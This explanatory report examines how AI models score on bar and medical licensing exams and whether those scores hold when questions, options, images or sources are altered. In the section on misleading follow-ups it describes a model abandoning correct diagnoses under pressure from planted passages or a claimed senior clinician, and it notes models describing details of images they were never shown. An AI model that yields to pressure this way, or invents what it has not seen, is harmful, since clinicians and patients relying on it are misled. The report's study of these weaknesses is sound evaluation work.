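# Why AI systems that pass professional exams can still misread meaning and context

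## What do AI systems score on bar and medical exams, and what does a score measure?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are computer systems that developers train first to continue text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Since late 2022, researchers have given these systems the exams that people must pass to practise law or medicine, and the scores have risen from failing to well above the pass mark. But a model can change a correct answer when someone rewords the question, or misjudge a message whose meaning depends on who is speaking and why.

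Those two observations conflict only if an exam score shows how well a system understands meaning. A person's score is a fair, if indirect, sign of understanding, but whether the same is true of a language model is an open question that depends first on how the model produces its answers.

### How a language model learns, and how it sits an exam

Training begins with a large collection of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a token it rated at 50 percent and about 4.6 for one it rated at 1 percent. An optimisation program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters rules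 of grammar, law or pharmacology. The model learns whatever helps it predict the next token, and because the text includes textbooks, statutes and practice questions, it learns a good deal of professional knowledge.

At this stage the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model adapted to legal and other professional documents, describes one sequence of later stages. The developers trained an existing model on another 200 billion tokens, selected from more than 19 trillion. Next they gave it pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusted it to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, have learned through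 this kind of training to write out long working before they answer.

The Thomson developers also removed any training text that shared a run of thirteen words with their test questions. They did this to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or their answers, so the model can reproduce answers from that data. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, so careful researchers look for questions too new or too private to be in it.

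The exam is a simple exchange of text. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the model a standing instruction to act as a helpful medical assistant, then sent it each question with the answer options and a request to think step by step. After the model had written out its reasoning, a second message asked for a single letter. Only the letter was scored, so a lucky guess earned full marks and good reasoning followed by the wrong letter earned none. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) entered Japanese exam questions into ordinary chat windows. They opened a new chat for each question, except where questions belonged to a linked series, and switched off memory and web search. A model tested this way can't look anything up, but it has been trained on far more text than any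 candidate could read, so the exam is not fully closed-book for it.

### The two exams

Much of the United States licenses lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), it has three parts: multiple-choice questions, essays, and a performance test in which candidates do simulated legal work, such as drafting a memorandum or a letter to a client. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE, 2026), which writes the exam, says the multiple-choice part has 200 questions over six hours. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25 percent right. This part is worth half of the 400 points, and the written parts are worth the other half. In 2023 the most common pass mark was 270. The exam is being phased out, and ten jurisdictions switched to a successor in July 2026. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing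 scores on the new exam's scale, 500 to 750, with the old ones.

Doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three stages, called Steps. Step 1 deals mostly with basic science, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge with decisions about diagnosis and treatment. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph, adds some test results and lists possible diagnoses or next steps. Much of the research on models relies on MedQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule for comparing models) drawn from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American test set has 1,273 questions with five options each. Researchers often use a version that drops one of the wrong options, as Florea and colleagues did, which raises the expected score for guessing from 20 to 25 percent.

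### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

In December 2022 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 failed the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that it scored about 17 points below the average human candidate but well above chance, and that it matched the average passing rate in evidence and torts. In many states, a score of roughly 58 to 62 percent on this part is enough to pass if the written work is adequate.

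Three months later OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, had run the test with two colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext. GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400, but the percentile drew far more attention than the score.

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so the same score can have different percentiles in different groups. GPT-4's percentile came from comparing its score with those of people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019. Many February candidates failed the previous July, and repeat takers tend to score lower. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) gives Illinois pass rates of 68 percent for a recent July sitting and 43 percent for February. California's February pass rate was also low in 2026,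 when 1,211 of 3,931 people (31 percent) passed, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam*.

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held GPT-4's score fixed and reworked its percentile against other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Written parts |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February sitting (the original basis) | about 90th | about 69th |
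| Illinois, July sitting | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last two rows rest on estimates, because the bar examiners do not publish score distributions. Martínez doubled the average multiple-choice score of first-time takers, 143.8, to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He assumed a bell curve and estimated its width from New York's pass rate and pass mark. GPT-4's score is about ten points above that average. For the final row, he removed everyone who scored below 270, which lowers GPT-4's percentile. In round numbers, suppose 62 of every 100 first-time takers scored below GPT-4, including 27 who failed. Removing those 27 leaves 73 people, of whom 35, or 48 percent, scored below GPT-4.

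Katz and Bommarito, whose draft paper gave the percentile only in a footnote, rejected the criticism. They told Reuters that the 90th percentile was if anything conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, when by anecdotal accounts students were learning more. These are reasons to think the score and the year were fair, but Martínez has the better case on the comparison group, because February sittings before the pandemic were also full of repeat takers.

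The dispute matters much less to whether GPT-4 passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 but doubted the grading of the written parts, where GPT-4 had scored about 140. It needed only 112 on those parts to reach 270, so it would have passed even if the graders had given it 25 points too many. The recalculation does undo the impression that GPT-4 wrote like a strong lawyer, because about 85% of people who had passed the exam did better on the written parts.

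### Law exams in 2025 and 2026

That argument no longer applies to newer models on multiple-choice questions. In March 2026 Descrybe, a legal software company, tested three general-purpose chatbots, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 200 bar questions to advertise its own product, which answered all of them correctly. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (Descrybe, 2026) reports that each chatbot missed between 13 and 23 questions, so they got 88.5 to 93.5 percent right. Descrybe had no motive to flatter its rivals, so these figures are more likely to be low than high. The first perfect score by a language model on an officially disclosed Law School Admission Test came a month later and is documented in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026). That test covers reasoning and reading rather than law.

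Results on written exams are more mixed. Law professors at the University of Maryland have given their final exams to successive models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo's grades ranged from D to B+. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that in spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s and nothing lower than a B. Two of its weaker grades had simple explanations. In administrative law, its training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, long a central precedent on deference to government agencies. In secured transactions, the professors forgot to include a key part of the instructions. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that a year later GPT-5.5 got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+, which the professors judged no clear improvement.

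Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on Indian law exams depended on the format. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), it beat the best human scores on all four multiple-choice exams. But on three written papers from the Supreme Court's exam for advocates-on-record, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total, by 9 to 50 points. Most of the gap came from procedure and leading cases, while three of the five graders scored Gemini higher on advocacy and ethics. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the threshold for admission to Taiwan's bar on the legal subjects, which admits the top third of candidates, though other models graded the answers.

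Researchers disagree about how far to trust AI models as graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* holds that human examiners remain indispensable wherever marks depend on the quality of an argument. But in *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had three legal experts and a panel of models rate the same 50 answers to Swiss law exams. They set aside each expert in turn and checked whether that expert or the panel came closer to the average of the other two experts. The panel came closer in 34 to 37 of the 50 cases, depending on the expert. Human marks are also an unreliable standard. Earlier research cited in *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) found that when many markers regrade the same law-exam answer, the highest and lowest marks differ by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18. Model grades seem reliable enough for ranking models against each other, but less so for deciding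 whether one has passed.

Zubaer and colleagues themselves relied on model grading for what is probably the most demanding recent law exam. They gave 32 models 81 unpublished cases from the University of Passau's preparation course for the German state examination. Each case states the facts in about 900 words and cites hardly any law. The model has to find the relevant provisions and write a full legal opinion. The course's solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52 provisions. On the grading scale, those solutions score 100 and an expert solution to the wrong case scores 0. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.42, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.10, and the other 30 models all scored below 44.

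The Maryland professors suspect a plateau, and they note that other legal benchmarks also seem to be levelling off. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard for legal reasoning tasks, the top eleven models in October 2026 all scored between 86.8 and 88.6 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on that leaderboard but nine points behind it on the German cases. At least part of the plateau therefore comes from tests that don't separate the top models well. A grading curve that stops at A+ has the same defect, and the professors acknowledge that eight exams are a small and noisy sample.

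Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports a study in which sixteen law professors, marking blind, preferred AI models' answers to their colleagues' in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The study used 40 contract-law questions of the kind a tutor handles, so it tested how well the models explain law to students and is only weak evidence of how they would perform on the bar exam.

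### Medical exams

AI systems have a longer and steadier record on medical exams than on bar exams. Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, pooled 120 evaluations from ten national exam systems and used 60 percent as a reference pass mark. GPT-3.5 averaged 56.3 percent, GPT-4 82.7 percent, GPT-4o 89.4 percent, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 95.4 percent, although the o1 average comes from only two evaluations.

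In tests by Florea and colleagues, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 95.84 percent on the four-option version of MedQA. It averaged 95.22 percent on official practice material for the three USMLE Steps. The older GPT-4o had already scored 91.04 percent on MedQA, which left little room for improvement. On the text-only reasoning items in MedXpertQA, a harder set of board-style questions, GPT-5 scored 56.96 percent and GPT-4o scored 30.63 percent. Florea and colleagues caution that leaked questions can inflate results for any model whose training data includes public text, and MedQA has been public for years.

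Results from the Japanese national exam partly address that worry. Liu and colleagues tested models on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams. The 2025 exam was officially released after the training cut-off of every model they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2 percent of the questions correctly, GPT-5 96.3, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1 and Grok-4 95.6. None did significantly worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2019 ones, which is evidence against the idea that the models had simply memorised the exam.

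All four models did worse on the questions that medical students also find difficult. GPT-5 scored 97.5 percent on the easy questions and 92.5 percent on the hard ones. A physician and a medical student who reviewed the errors found models selecting more than one option where only one was allowed, confusing left and right on scans, and having trouble deciding what to do first in cases with a lot of context. The third kind of error is the most interesting because it involves weighing a situation rather than recalling a fact, but the models made so few errors overall that it accounts for only a handful of questions. Developers have since replaced all four models.

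### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to attempts to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and psychologists were working on the problem long before computer scientists were. The components of construct validity include content validity, which is whether the questions cover all the important parts of the ability, and predictive validity, which is whether the score predicts later performance. A test can have high content validity and still have low predictive validity.

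A score is an imperfect measure of how much of a subject a model knows, because it also depends on the format of the questions. Fan and colleagues took 385 Swiss law questions, each with five statements to judge true or false, and varied only how many combinations of answers the model could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.6 percent right with four options and 35.6 percent with 32. They interpret the drop as a sign of guessing and reliance on spurious signals. Both may contribute, but the arithmetic suggests a simpler cause. Five statements allow exactly 32 combinations of true and false, so with all 32 as options a model has to judge every statement correctly, whereas with four it can often eliminate the wrong options after judging one or two statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 81 percent of the time, independently, would get all five right about 35 percent of the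 time. A law student with similar gaps in knowledge would also score lower with 32 options than with four.

The bigger difficulty is inferring other skills from the knowledge an exam tests. Examiners designed licensing exams for people, and people who have the knowledge tend to have skills the exam doesn't test. A candidate who picks the right drug for a patient described in a paragraph has normally also spent years on hospital wards, can take a history, and notices when a patient has misunderstood a question. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) describes the USMLE as a proxy for readiness to practise, much as the SAT is a proxy for success at college. A language model reaches the same answers by a different route. It may have the other skills too, but data on human candidates cannot show this, so researchers have to test models for them directly.

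Kasagga and colleagues are less concerned, and regard licensing exams as reliable benchmarks for models because the exams are uniform and have strong content validity. They are right about content, and a score of 95 percent is good evidence that a model can produce a large body of medical knowledge on demand. But good coverage of the syllabus does not establish that an exam can predict whether a model is ready for patients. Exams are an imperfect guide to human doctors and lawyers too. Licensing bodies appear to agree, since they also require supervised training or a character check.

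Olawale Salaudeen, who helped organise a Stanford workshop on AI measurement, argues that similar behaviour in models and people may well come from quite different traits (Stanford HAI, *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, 2026). A word such as "reasoning" could then mean one thing for a model and another for a person. The workshop's participants did not agree on whether AI systems have a property such as reasoning at all.

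### A working meaning of "understanding"

In this report, a model understands a kind of question to the extent that its answers change when the question's meaning changes and stay the same when it doesn't. Researchers can check this by observing the model's behaviour. Philosophers have proposed accounts of understanding that require more than behaviour, and this definition leaves open whether they are right.

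An exam question might ask which drug to give a woman with a urinary infection. Changing her name, reordering the options or rephrasing a sentence should not affect which drug is right, but adding that she is pregnant may well. Researchers call a deliberate change like these a perturbation, and brittleness is a large loss of accuracy after a change that should not matter. A test needs both kinds of change, because a model that always answers B would be unaffected by rephrasing but would also ignore the pregnancy. Even a model that responds to the pregnancy may have misread the question. If it switches drugs whenever the word "pregnant" appears, it will also switch when the sentence says that she is not pregnant.

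The definition allows for degrees, and it also applies to people, who can make mistakes when a question is awkwardly worded. A fair test therefore needs human answers to the same altered questions where possible. It also needs to include the unaltered questions more than once, because many models generate their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time.

Ku found that shuffling the answer options and varying the prompt did not meaningfully change the scores of eight recent reasoning models on a law school admission test. Removing the reasoning that the models write before answering lowered the scores of the best of them by up to 8 percentage points, so a model's score with this reasoning switched on may not hold when it is off.

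The same words can also mean different things depending on who says them. "I'm going to kill you" is a threat from a stalker and a joke from a chess opponent, so a reader has to know who is speaking. A multiple-choice exam barely tests this ability, because the question supplies all the context a candidate is supposed to need.

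## Do medical exam scores hold when the questions are changed?

AI models usually score lower on medical exam questions when researchers change the options, add misleading information or remove an image. The drop ranges from a few points to most of the score, depending on the model and the change. Some changes probably make the questions harder for doctors too, but most of the researchers did not measure by how much.

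### Replacing the right answer

One MedQA question has the correct answer "Reassurance", which in a licensing exam normally means that the patient needs no further test or treatment. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced that option with "None of the other answers" and left the patient's condition the same. A candidate who has worked out that the patient needs only reassurance will choose the new option, while one who picks whatever seems to fit the symptoms best will choose one of the others, all of which are wrong.

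Bedi and colleagues made this change to 100 questions. Deleting the best answer can leave another defensible one, so a clinician checked each question, and 68 went into the test. Six models answered the original and changed versions in March and April 2025, writing out their reasoning before each answer. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.65 to 83.82 percent, OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.59 to 79.41 percent, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 80.88 to 42.65 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points.

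The two models that fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only reasoning models in the group. DeepSeek-R1 answered six fewer questions correctly, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its drop runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points, so the test only roughly measures how much the change affects a reasoning model. Llama answered 26 fewer of the 68 questions correctly, a drop far too large to be chance.

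The original question requires choosing the best option, while the changed one also requires judging whether the best remaining option is good enough. Bedi and colleagues are therefore too strict when they say that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for exam writers, warns that "none of the above" forces candidates to weigh each option against every answer that isn't listed. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists the phrase among flaws that can stop well-prepared students from showing what they know. Negatively phrased questions on Spain's residency exam are also harder for human candidates, according to *Improving the ability to discriminate medical multiple-choice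 questions*.

Doctors would therefore probably lose some points too. Bedi and colleagues didn't test any doctors, so we don't know how many points they would lose, but it would be surprising if competent doctors fell from 81 percent to 43 percent. The objection could explain most of DeepSeek-R1's drop, but probably not most of Llama's.

Another weakness of the test is that "None of the other answers" is correct in all 68 changed questions. A model that always chose it would score 100 percent, and a model that had learned to avoid such options would score badly however much medicine it knew. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found the first problem when they tried a similar swap on 21 models in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33 to 61 percent on the Polish final exam for medical graduates because it chose "None of the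 answers is correct" too readily.

Scores fell for nearly all the other models. On the English version of that exam, Qwen3.5-122B, the strongest, went from 88.99 to 56.97 percent, and Llama-3.3-70B went from 82.61 to 14.12 percent. The same Llama model scored 42.65 percent in Bedi and colleagues' test, where it wrote out its reasoning first, whereas Lasik and colleagues asked for only the letter of the answer. The two exams differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the smaller losses of the reasoning models. Lasik and colleagues did not test the flagship commercial models.

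### Taking the options away

Hiding the answer options avoids the peculiarities of "none of the above" and is closer to how a doctor works. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did this in September 2026 with fourteen models that were fairly recent at the time. They used 3,076 questions from four public benchmarks: the American part of MedQA; MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams; MedBullets, a set of USMLE practice cases; and PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts.

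When the models could see the answer options, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the best MedQA score, 94.7 percent, above the reference score of 87 percent for human experts. The same two models led on MedMCQA with 83.8 percent, below the experts' 90 percent.

Nananukul and Kejriwal then withheld the options from every question except those in PubMedQA, which has no real list of options to hide. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each free-text answer with the official one. For the twelve main models, mean accuracy on these 2,576 questions fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, from 89.8 to 65.9 percent. The two MedGemma models, which Google trained specially for medicine, had the largest drops, 40.0 and 37.6 points. The two extra models, added to check the effect of size, lost 27 and 30 points.

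They conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects a model's ability to use the answer options. That seems right, but the part is smaller than the 31-point drop suggests.

One possible explanation for the drop is guessing. If a model can produce the right answer unaided to 50.9 percent of questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, it will get a quarter of the remaining 49.1 percent right, which adds about 12 points. Guessing could therefore account for more than a third of the drop. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on MedQA fell from 94.7 to 76.5 percent, and by the same calculation, guessing would leave about 12 of those 18 points unexplained.

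The unexplained part probably comes from recognising the right answer on sight or ruling out the wrong ones, as human candidates also do. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* found that students scored higher on average on questions with implausible wrong options. The experts' reference scores are for multiple choice only, so how far doctors' scores would fall without the options is unknown.

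Some questions also make little sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. A model could write a true statement about the tooth and still fail to match the official answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not filter out such questions, and MedMCQA had the largest average drop of the three benchmarks, 35.6 points. Lasik and colleagues did filter their questions before hiding the options, but the medical experts who marked the answers still rejected 167 of 1,200 items because the question was unclear or invalid.

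Some models also seem to have written much less reasoning when the answer options were removed. Published token counts show that Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without them. These totals include the prompts, which were shorter without the options. But the total for Llama 3.1 8B, an older model that does not reason at length, fell only from about 1,700 to 400, so shorter prompts cannot explain most of Qwen's change. Qwen 3.5 9B's score also fell by 36.8 points, the most of any general-purpose model. On the law school admission test, removing written reasoning lowered the best models' scores by up to 8 points, and writing less reasoning may have lowered scores here too.

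Harsh marking is a less likely explanation. A veterinarian with training in pathology and pharmacology reviewed 50 of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts and agreed with all 25 rejections, although 25 is too few to rule out an error of several points. The model judge used by Lasik and colleagues was too lenient, which would inflate open-ended scores. It accepted 270 of 743 answers, while medical experts accepted 220, and its agreement with the experts was 0.649 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

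Multiple-choice answers can hide mistakes, because a model can choose the right option after rejecting a wrong one for a bad reason. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to justify each choice on Spanish exam questions for which physicians had published explanations. Depending on the model, in 13 to 38 percent of correct answers the model rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason. For example, MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer for a former smoker who had developed clubbed fingers, but it ruled out pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that this disease does not usually cause clubbing, when it is a classic cause. The percentages are approximate because another model graded the reasons and sometimes misread justifications containing double negatives.

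### Have the models memorised the questions?

All four benchmarks are public, so the models could have seen the questions in training, which could have raised their scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by showing each model only the four options and asking it to write the missing question. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna rebuilt about one question in four, and the weakest model rebuilt about one in eleven.

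A model can infer much of a question from its answer options, so these reconstructions don't necessarily show memorization. Four heart drugs, for example, suggest a question about treating a heart condition, and a capable model can often guess which one. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 of the successful reconstructions and judged that the options plus textbook knowledge were enough to produce 107 of them. None contained a distinctive detail from the original, but this is weak evidence against memorization because the instructions had told the models not to invent details about the patient. In a better test, the models received the first half of each of 180 questions and were asked to complete the text exactly. When the prompt named the benchmark, 10 of 2,160 completions matched the original nearly word for word, compared with 4 when it did not.

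The most direct evidence that the scores don't depend mainly on memory is the accuracy on questions that a model could not rebuild, which made up between 73 and 91 percent of the total. Accuracy on these questions averaged 81.0 percent, against 88.4 percent on the questions that the models could rebuild. Even that gap may have little to do with memory, because questions that are easier to answer are also easier to rebuild. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, they found no significant link between rebuilding it and answering it correctly.

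The models' mistakes also suggest that they had not memorised the official answers. All twelve main models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. A model that had memorised the official answers would have given those answers too.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also included a Spanish exam from January 2026, which candidates sat after developers had released all four models. Each model scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher on it than on the earlier exams. This result and the similar one from the Japanese exam make it unlikely that high scores come mainly from memorising particular questions. But a model might still have learned patterns common to exam questions, such as which diagnosis usually follows which symptoms.

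### Questions designed to defeat habit

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins described how people who have learned one way of solving a problem keep using it when it no longer works. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 medical questions to provoke this effect in language models.

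One question describes a patient who has no brain but includes details that would normally suggest a brain bleed, such as a blood-thinning drug. GPT-4o noted an abnormal brain-wave recording and concluded that a bleed was possible. Another question gives a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 chose to repeat the measurement on the patient's forehead with a special cuff, though no such cuff exists. In a third, a patient appears to be unconscious, and GPT-4o missed the obvious first step of trying to wake the patient. About half of the questions let the candidate ask for more information, which is sometimes the right choice.

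Kim and colleagues also gave the questions to five doctors, a human comparison that the other tests lack. The doctors averaged 66 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52 percent, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50 percent, and o1 48 percent. Most of the other models scored lower. The questions were hard for people, but that does not explain why the models did worse than the doctors.

The official answers may have been wrong or ambiguous. To check, Kim and colleagues looked at DeepSeek-R1's answers over 15 runs to the 20 questions that most of the doctors missed. It was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. They argue that its answers would have varied more if the questions were bad. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can also be consistently wrong about a bad question, or consistently agree with a bad answer key.

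Five doctors are too few to give a precise human score. Kim and colleagues also chose situations that they expected to trip models up, and they acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet them in practice. The 14-point gap is therefore a poor guide to the gap on ordinary cases. The individual errors are more informative, because the question mentions that the patient's brain is missing, and a model that followed the meaning would have ruled out the bleed.

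Longer reasoning did not clearly solve the problem, since o1, a reasoning model, scored slightly below two non-reasoning models. But every model in the study except DeepSeek-R1 dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

### Misleading information after a correct answer

Doctors often receive new information after reaching a diagnosis, and some of it is irrelevant. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five models answer the 1,273 American MedQA questions, then sent a follow-up message. In the most damaging version, the user claimed to have found relevant information and asked the model to reconsider. GPT-4.1 had written this information in advance, with instructions to support the second most likely option while staying medically accurate and not contradicting the right answer.

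With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 91.2 to 13.5 percent, and GPT-4.1 fell from 92.5 to 47.8 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so Claude was mostly choosing wrong answers because of the passage. When the user instead introduced the same text as "additional context to consider", Claude's score rose to 29.9 percent and GPT-4.1's to 49.0 percent.

Claude's accuracy fell to 54.0 percent when a second message said only that a senior clinician believed a particular wrong option was correct, while GPT-4.1's stayed at 92.0 percent. One question asked which part of the female reproductive tract has the same single layer of cube-shaped cells as the thyroid. Claude kept its correct answer, the ovaries, when the user said that several colleagues had chosen the vulva, but switched when the user said that a senior clinician preferred it. Claude justified the change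 by pointing out that small glands in the vulva contain such cells.

Questioning alone causes some of this loss. Claude's score fell to 81.5 percent when it was asked to check its reasoning again, with no hint of another answer. The other four models' scores barely changed. Manczak and colleagues also sent several misleading messages in a row. In 85 percent of the combinations, the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and some models partly recovered.

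These results are harder to interpret than a drop caused by reordering the options. The new passage is an argument for a different answer, and a sensible reader should sometimes change their mind in response. A junior doctor might also give way to a senior colleague, and the study has no human answers for comparison. But the passages were supposed to be compatible with the right answer, so a reader who understood the case well could have accepted the information and kept the diagnosis. Claude had already answered most of the questions correctly, which suggests that the main problem was too much deference rather than missing medical knowledge.

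### Removing or swapping the image

Many exam questions come with an X-ray, a scan or a photograph. If a model's answers depend on what the image shows, its accuracy should fall when the image is removed. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models this way on questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did the same with two small open models on 171 Spanish exam questions, and also tested them with images from different questions.

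| Model and questions | Own image | No image | Another question's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, NEJM | 80.89% | 67.56% | not tested |
| GPT-5, *JAMA* | 86.59% | 82.91% | not tested |
| GPT-5, 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.28% | 37.71% | not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B, Spanish exam | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma-27B, Spanish exam | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

A high score without the image is not always suspicious, because many of the questions describe the patient in enough detail for a doctor to answer from the text alone. Each model answered more than half of the Spanish questions correctly whichever image it had, which puts those questions in this group.

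The third row covers 175 questions that clinicians had agreed were impossible to answer without the image. In many of them, the text did little more than ask for the diagnosis. Guessing among five options would give 20 percent, yet GPT-5 scored 37.71 percent. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent because it usually declined to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing but was marked as an error.

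Gu and colleagues traced part of GPT-5's advantage to the incorrect answer options. When they replaced all of them with options from unrelated questions, its accuracy without the image dropped to exactly 20 percent. The original options must have contained some clue to the right answer or helped the model recognise a question it had seen before. With the image, the same replacement raised accuracy from 66.3 to 90.9 percent, as expected, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

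Clues of this kind can make a test of image reading almost worthless. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a small model trained only on the text of questions and answers. On new questions from a chest radiology benchmark, it beat both the leading image-reading models and human radiologists without access to the X-rays. This is mainly a fault in the benchmark, but it means that a high score there cannot show that a model reads X-rays well. The leading models also confidently described details, such as number plates and expiry dates, of images they had not been given.

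The Spanish results suggest that the two small models gained nothing from the images overall. Removing or swapping an image changed 13 to 20 percent of their answers, but about as many became right as became wrong. Both models answered without written reasoning, and larger models may make better use of images.

There is some evidence that GPT-5 uses the images in medical exam questions. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, which they interpret as a brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. But if GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have repeated its earlier answers. Since 83.3 percent of those were right for the old images, at most 16.7 percent could have been right for the new ones. GPT-5 must therefore have switched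 to the new correct answer on at least a third of the questions, and only the image had changed. Some of its remaining errors may be due to the new images, which Gu and colleagues say could have been harder to interpret.

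## Do legal answers hold when the wording or the sources are changed?

AI models often change their legal answers when researchers alter the source documents or the form of the question. In close cases, some models have given different answers to exactly the same question. Most of the largest changes occurred when researchers planted misleading text or tested models that were small or are now old, so they probably overstate how much plain rewording would change a current leading model's answers.

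Tests of this kind are harder to design in law than in medicine. A drug that cures an infection in one country will also cure it in another, but whether a legal rule applies depends on the place, the date and the rank of its source. A national statute, for example, usually overrides a city's bylaw. Changing a single word can also decide a case, even though much longer edits can have no effect on the outcome.

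### Which changes should matter

Suppose a city requires landlords to return deposits within 14 days for leases signed on or after 1 March 2026. A nurse signs a lease on 3 March, and when she moves out, her landlord takes 20 days to return the deposit. He has broken the rule, and he would have broken it if she were a plumber. If she had signed on 27 February, the rule would not have covered her lease. If a model understands the question, its answer should change with the signing date but not with the tenant's job.

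*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite built on this distinction, using Chinese criminal law. It includes 8,000 pairs of cases. Each pair has an original and an edited version, and a label records whether the edit should change which articles apply. In the edited version of one bribery case, the suspect turns himself in, so Article 67 also applies. Other edits change the sum of money involved or whether the suspect acted on purpose.

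When an edit should have changed the answer, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right articles about 69 percent of the time. A system that Chen and colleagues built on the same model reached 77 percent. It uses one copy of the model to write arguments for the prosecution, another to write arguments for the defence, and a logic program to check whether the facts meet each condition in the statute. The breakdown by type of edit for this system covers only 296 cases, so the scores may be based on a small part of the 8,000.

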